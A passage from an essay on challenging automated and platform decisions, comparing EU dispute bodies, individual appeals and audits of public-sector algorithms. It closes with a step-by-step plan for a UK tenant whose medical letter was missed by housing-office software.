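People challenge decisions with the platform itself far more often than they go to a dispute body. The European Commission has counted about 165 million challenges to platforms' own decisions over roughly two years, and platforms reversed their decisions in about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. As with health insurance appeals, these rates cover only contested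 decisions.

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received nearly 10,000 disputes in roughly its first ten months, but only about a third fell within its remit. Users won more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. That figure includes cases the centre decided in the user's favour by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. A default is a sensible penalty for withholding evidence, but it doesn't show that the platform's original decision was wrong.

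The dispute bodies' decisions are not binding, but platforms must cooperate in good faith and publish the share of decisions they carry out, so the public can see which platforms ignore them. The bodies may also be biased towards users, because users choose the body and one that often sides with them will attract more cases.

A similar body could work for the tenant if the office paid a fixed fee for each case. Somebody outside the office would read her application and medical letter, which might take half an hour, longer than it takes to review a deleted post. The body's decisions would have to bind the office, because another family may take the flat while the two sides argue. The default rule would transfer particularly well. If the office couldn't produce the documents its officer had read, the tenant would win a fresh decision.

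### Individual rights or audits?

Some people think these individual routes are a poor use of effort, and that audits and collective action would protect more people. Patients appealed only 0.3% of marketplace insurance denials in 2024, which supports this view. Many errors are also systematic, like those from Idaho's faulty records, and statistical analysis rather than appeals revealed the disparities in the UK's model for benefit advances.

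An audit can cover everyone, including people who would never complain. Caputo wants courts to check that agencies have audited their AI, and proposes that some changes to a model should require a new public procedure, as a change to a regulation does. This would close a gap, because an audit of an earlier version is weak evidence about the current one.

Audits find only the problems that somebody decides to test for. Amsterdam corrected bias in its welfare model during testing, but the model still produced biased results with real applicants. Idaho didn't test its tool at all. Some of the strongest evidence against the tool came from individual reviews, which raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. Abolishing those reviews saved the state some work, but it also removed the best warning that the tool was failing.

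Public oversight can also disappear when government policy changes. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The main US employment regulator had earlier supported Mobley's case. Mobley could continue the case because he had his own right to sue.

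Abiri gives a different reason for individual rights, based on research into why people accept authority. People are more willing to accept even a bad outcome if they get reasons they can understand and a chance to be heard. An accurate system that offers neither will look arbitrary to them. This is a good reason to offer reviews, but acceptance is a risky measure of their success, because a courteous hearing might also lead people to accept a wrong decision.

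Collective action still depends on individuals complaining. Sixteen people had to come forward in Idaho, and one man started the case against Workday. Collective action is also expensive, and too slow for someone who can no longer manage the stairs and needs a decision this summer. The Idaho claimants' lawyers had earned about $400,000 in fees by 2016, with years of litigation still ahead.

The two approaches work best when an individual finding leads to a wider check. If the ombudsman for English councils discovers during an investigation that the same fault may have harmed other people, it can already look into their cases too. One tenant's missing letter could therefore lead it to examine every application with a scanned letter, without a lawsuit.

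### The order of steps for the tenant

Suppose the office's refusal letter is dated 1 June. Official guidance treats 21 days as a reasonable time to ask for a review, so the tenant should assume she has until 22 June unless the letter gives a different date. The office may send her data too late for that, because it has until 1 July to reply, or until 1 September with the full extension. By September it would probably also be too late to claim judicial review of the original refusal.

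She should use the routes in this order:

1. **Ask for the review at once.** She encloses the medical letter, asks for the correction too, and says that more evidence will follow.
2. **Request the data on the same day.** She also asks the office to keep its records of the case.
3. **Get advice in June.** A housing charity, law centre or legal aid solicitor can check the deadlines and tell her whether she has a claim for judicial review.
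4. **Add the new evidence.** If the data show that nobody opened the letter, she sends that page to the reviewer.
5. **Prepare for court before the review ends.** A refusal on review normally starts a new time limit, but the office may argue that her real complaint is about the first decision. She should therefore work towards the end of August. Her solicitor would usually give the office 14 days to respond before filing a claim, so the warning letter should go out by early August, even if the review is still running.
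6. **Choose between the court and the ombudsman.** The court suits a clear legal error and an urgent need. The ombudsman suits delay and poor handling, or a tenant who can't get a lawyer. She should choose before filing, because the ombudsman generally won't investigate a matter that she has already taken to court.
7. **Complain about the data separately.** She complains to the office first and then to the ICO. Neither complaint extends any other deadline.

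She may also have a discrimination claim, because software that loses medical letters is likely to harm disabled applicants more than others. She would have until about the end of November to bring it, and would need figures on how often the software missed such letters. She can pursue the review before bringing the claim, but she should request the figures in June.

If she had been refused a benefit instead, the tribunal would come straight after the department's own reconsideration, since it could replace the decision.

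If the office agrees at the first step, she can skip the remaining steps. She should still tell the ombudsman or the ICO that the software missed a scanned letter, because the office may correct her application without checking anyone else's.
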